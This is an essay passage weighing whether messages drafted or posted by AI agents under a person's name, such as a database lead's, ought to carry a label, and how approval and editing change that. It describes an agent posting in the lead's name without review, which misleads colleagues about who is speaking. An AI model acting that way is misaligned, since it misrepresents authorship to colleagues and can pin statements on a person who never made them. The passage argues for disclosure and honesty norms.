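None of the objections is convincing when an agent posts in the database lead's name without review. The label adds only a few words, and it corrects a false impression about who is speaking. The agent wrote the whole post, so it was clearly writing rather than editing, and nobody has met the duty to check the post. The lead may lose some esteem when colleagues see the label, but without it the lead could get the blame for a statement they never made. It may be better to stop the agent from using the lead's name at all.

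Posts that a person approves are harder to label, because approval can mean a thorough check or a quick click. If the database lead examined the test results and approved the agent's exact words, the lead has effectively made the statement, and the record should show this. If the lead saw only an "Allow" button, naming the lead as reviewer would be more misleading than naming only the agent.

People can reasonably disagree about whether to label pasted AI drafts that the sender has edited and checked. To study whether AI-drafted messages contain more errors, a team needs some record of which messages were AI-drafted, and other agents might use such a label too. But both uses depend on every sender's honesty, and honest senders would bear the disclosure penalty. A team could instead require senders to check the facts, say when they haven't, and answer truthfully if a colleague asks whether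 an AI wrote the message.
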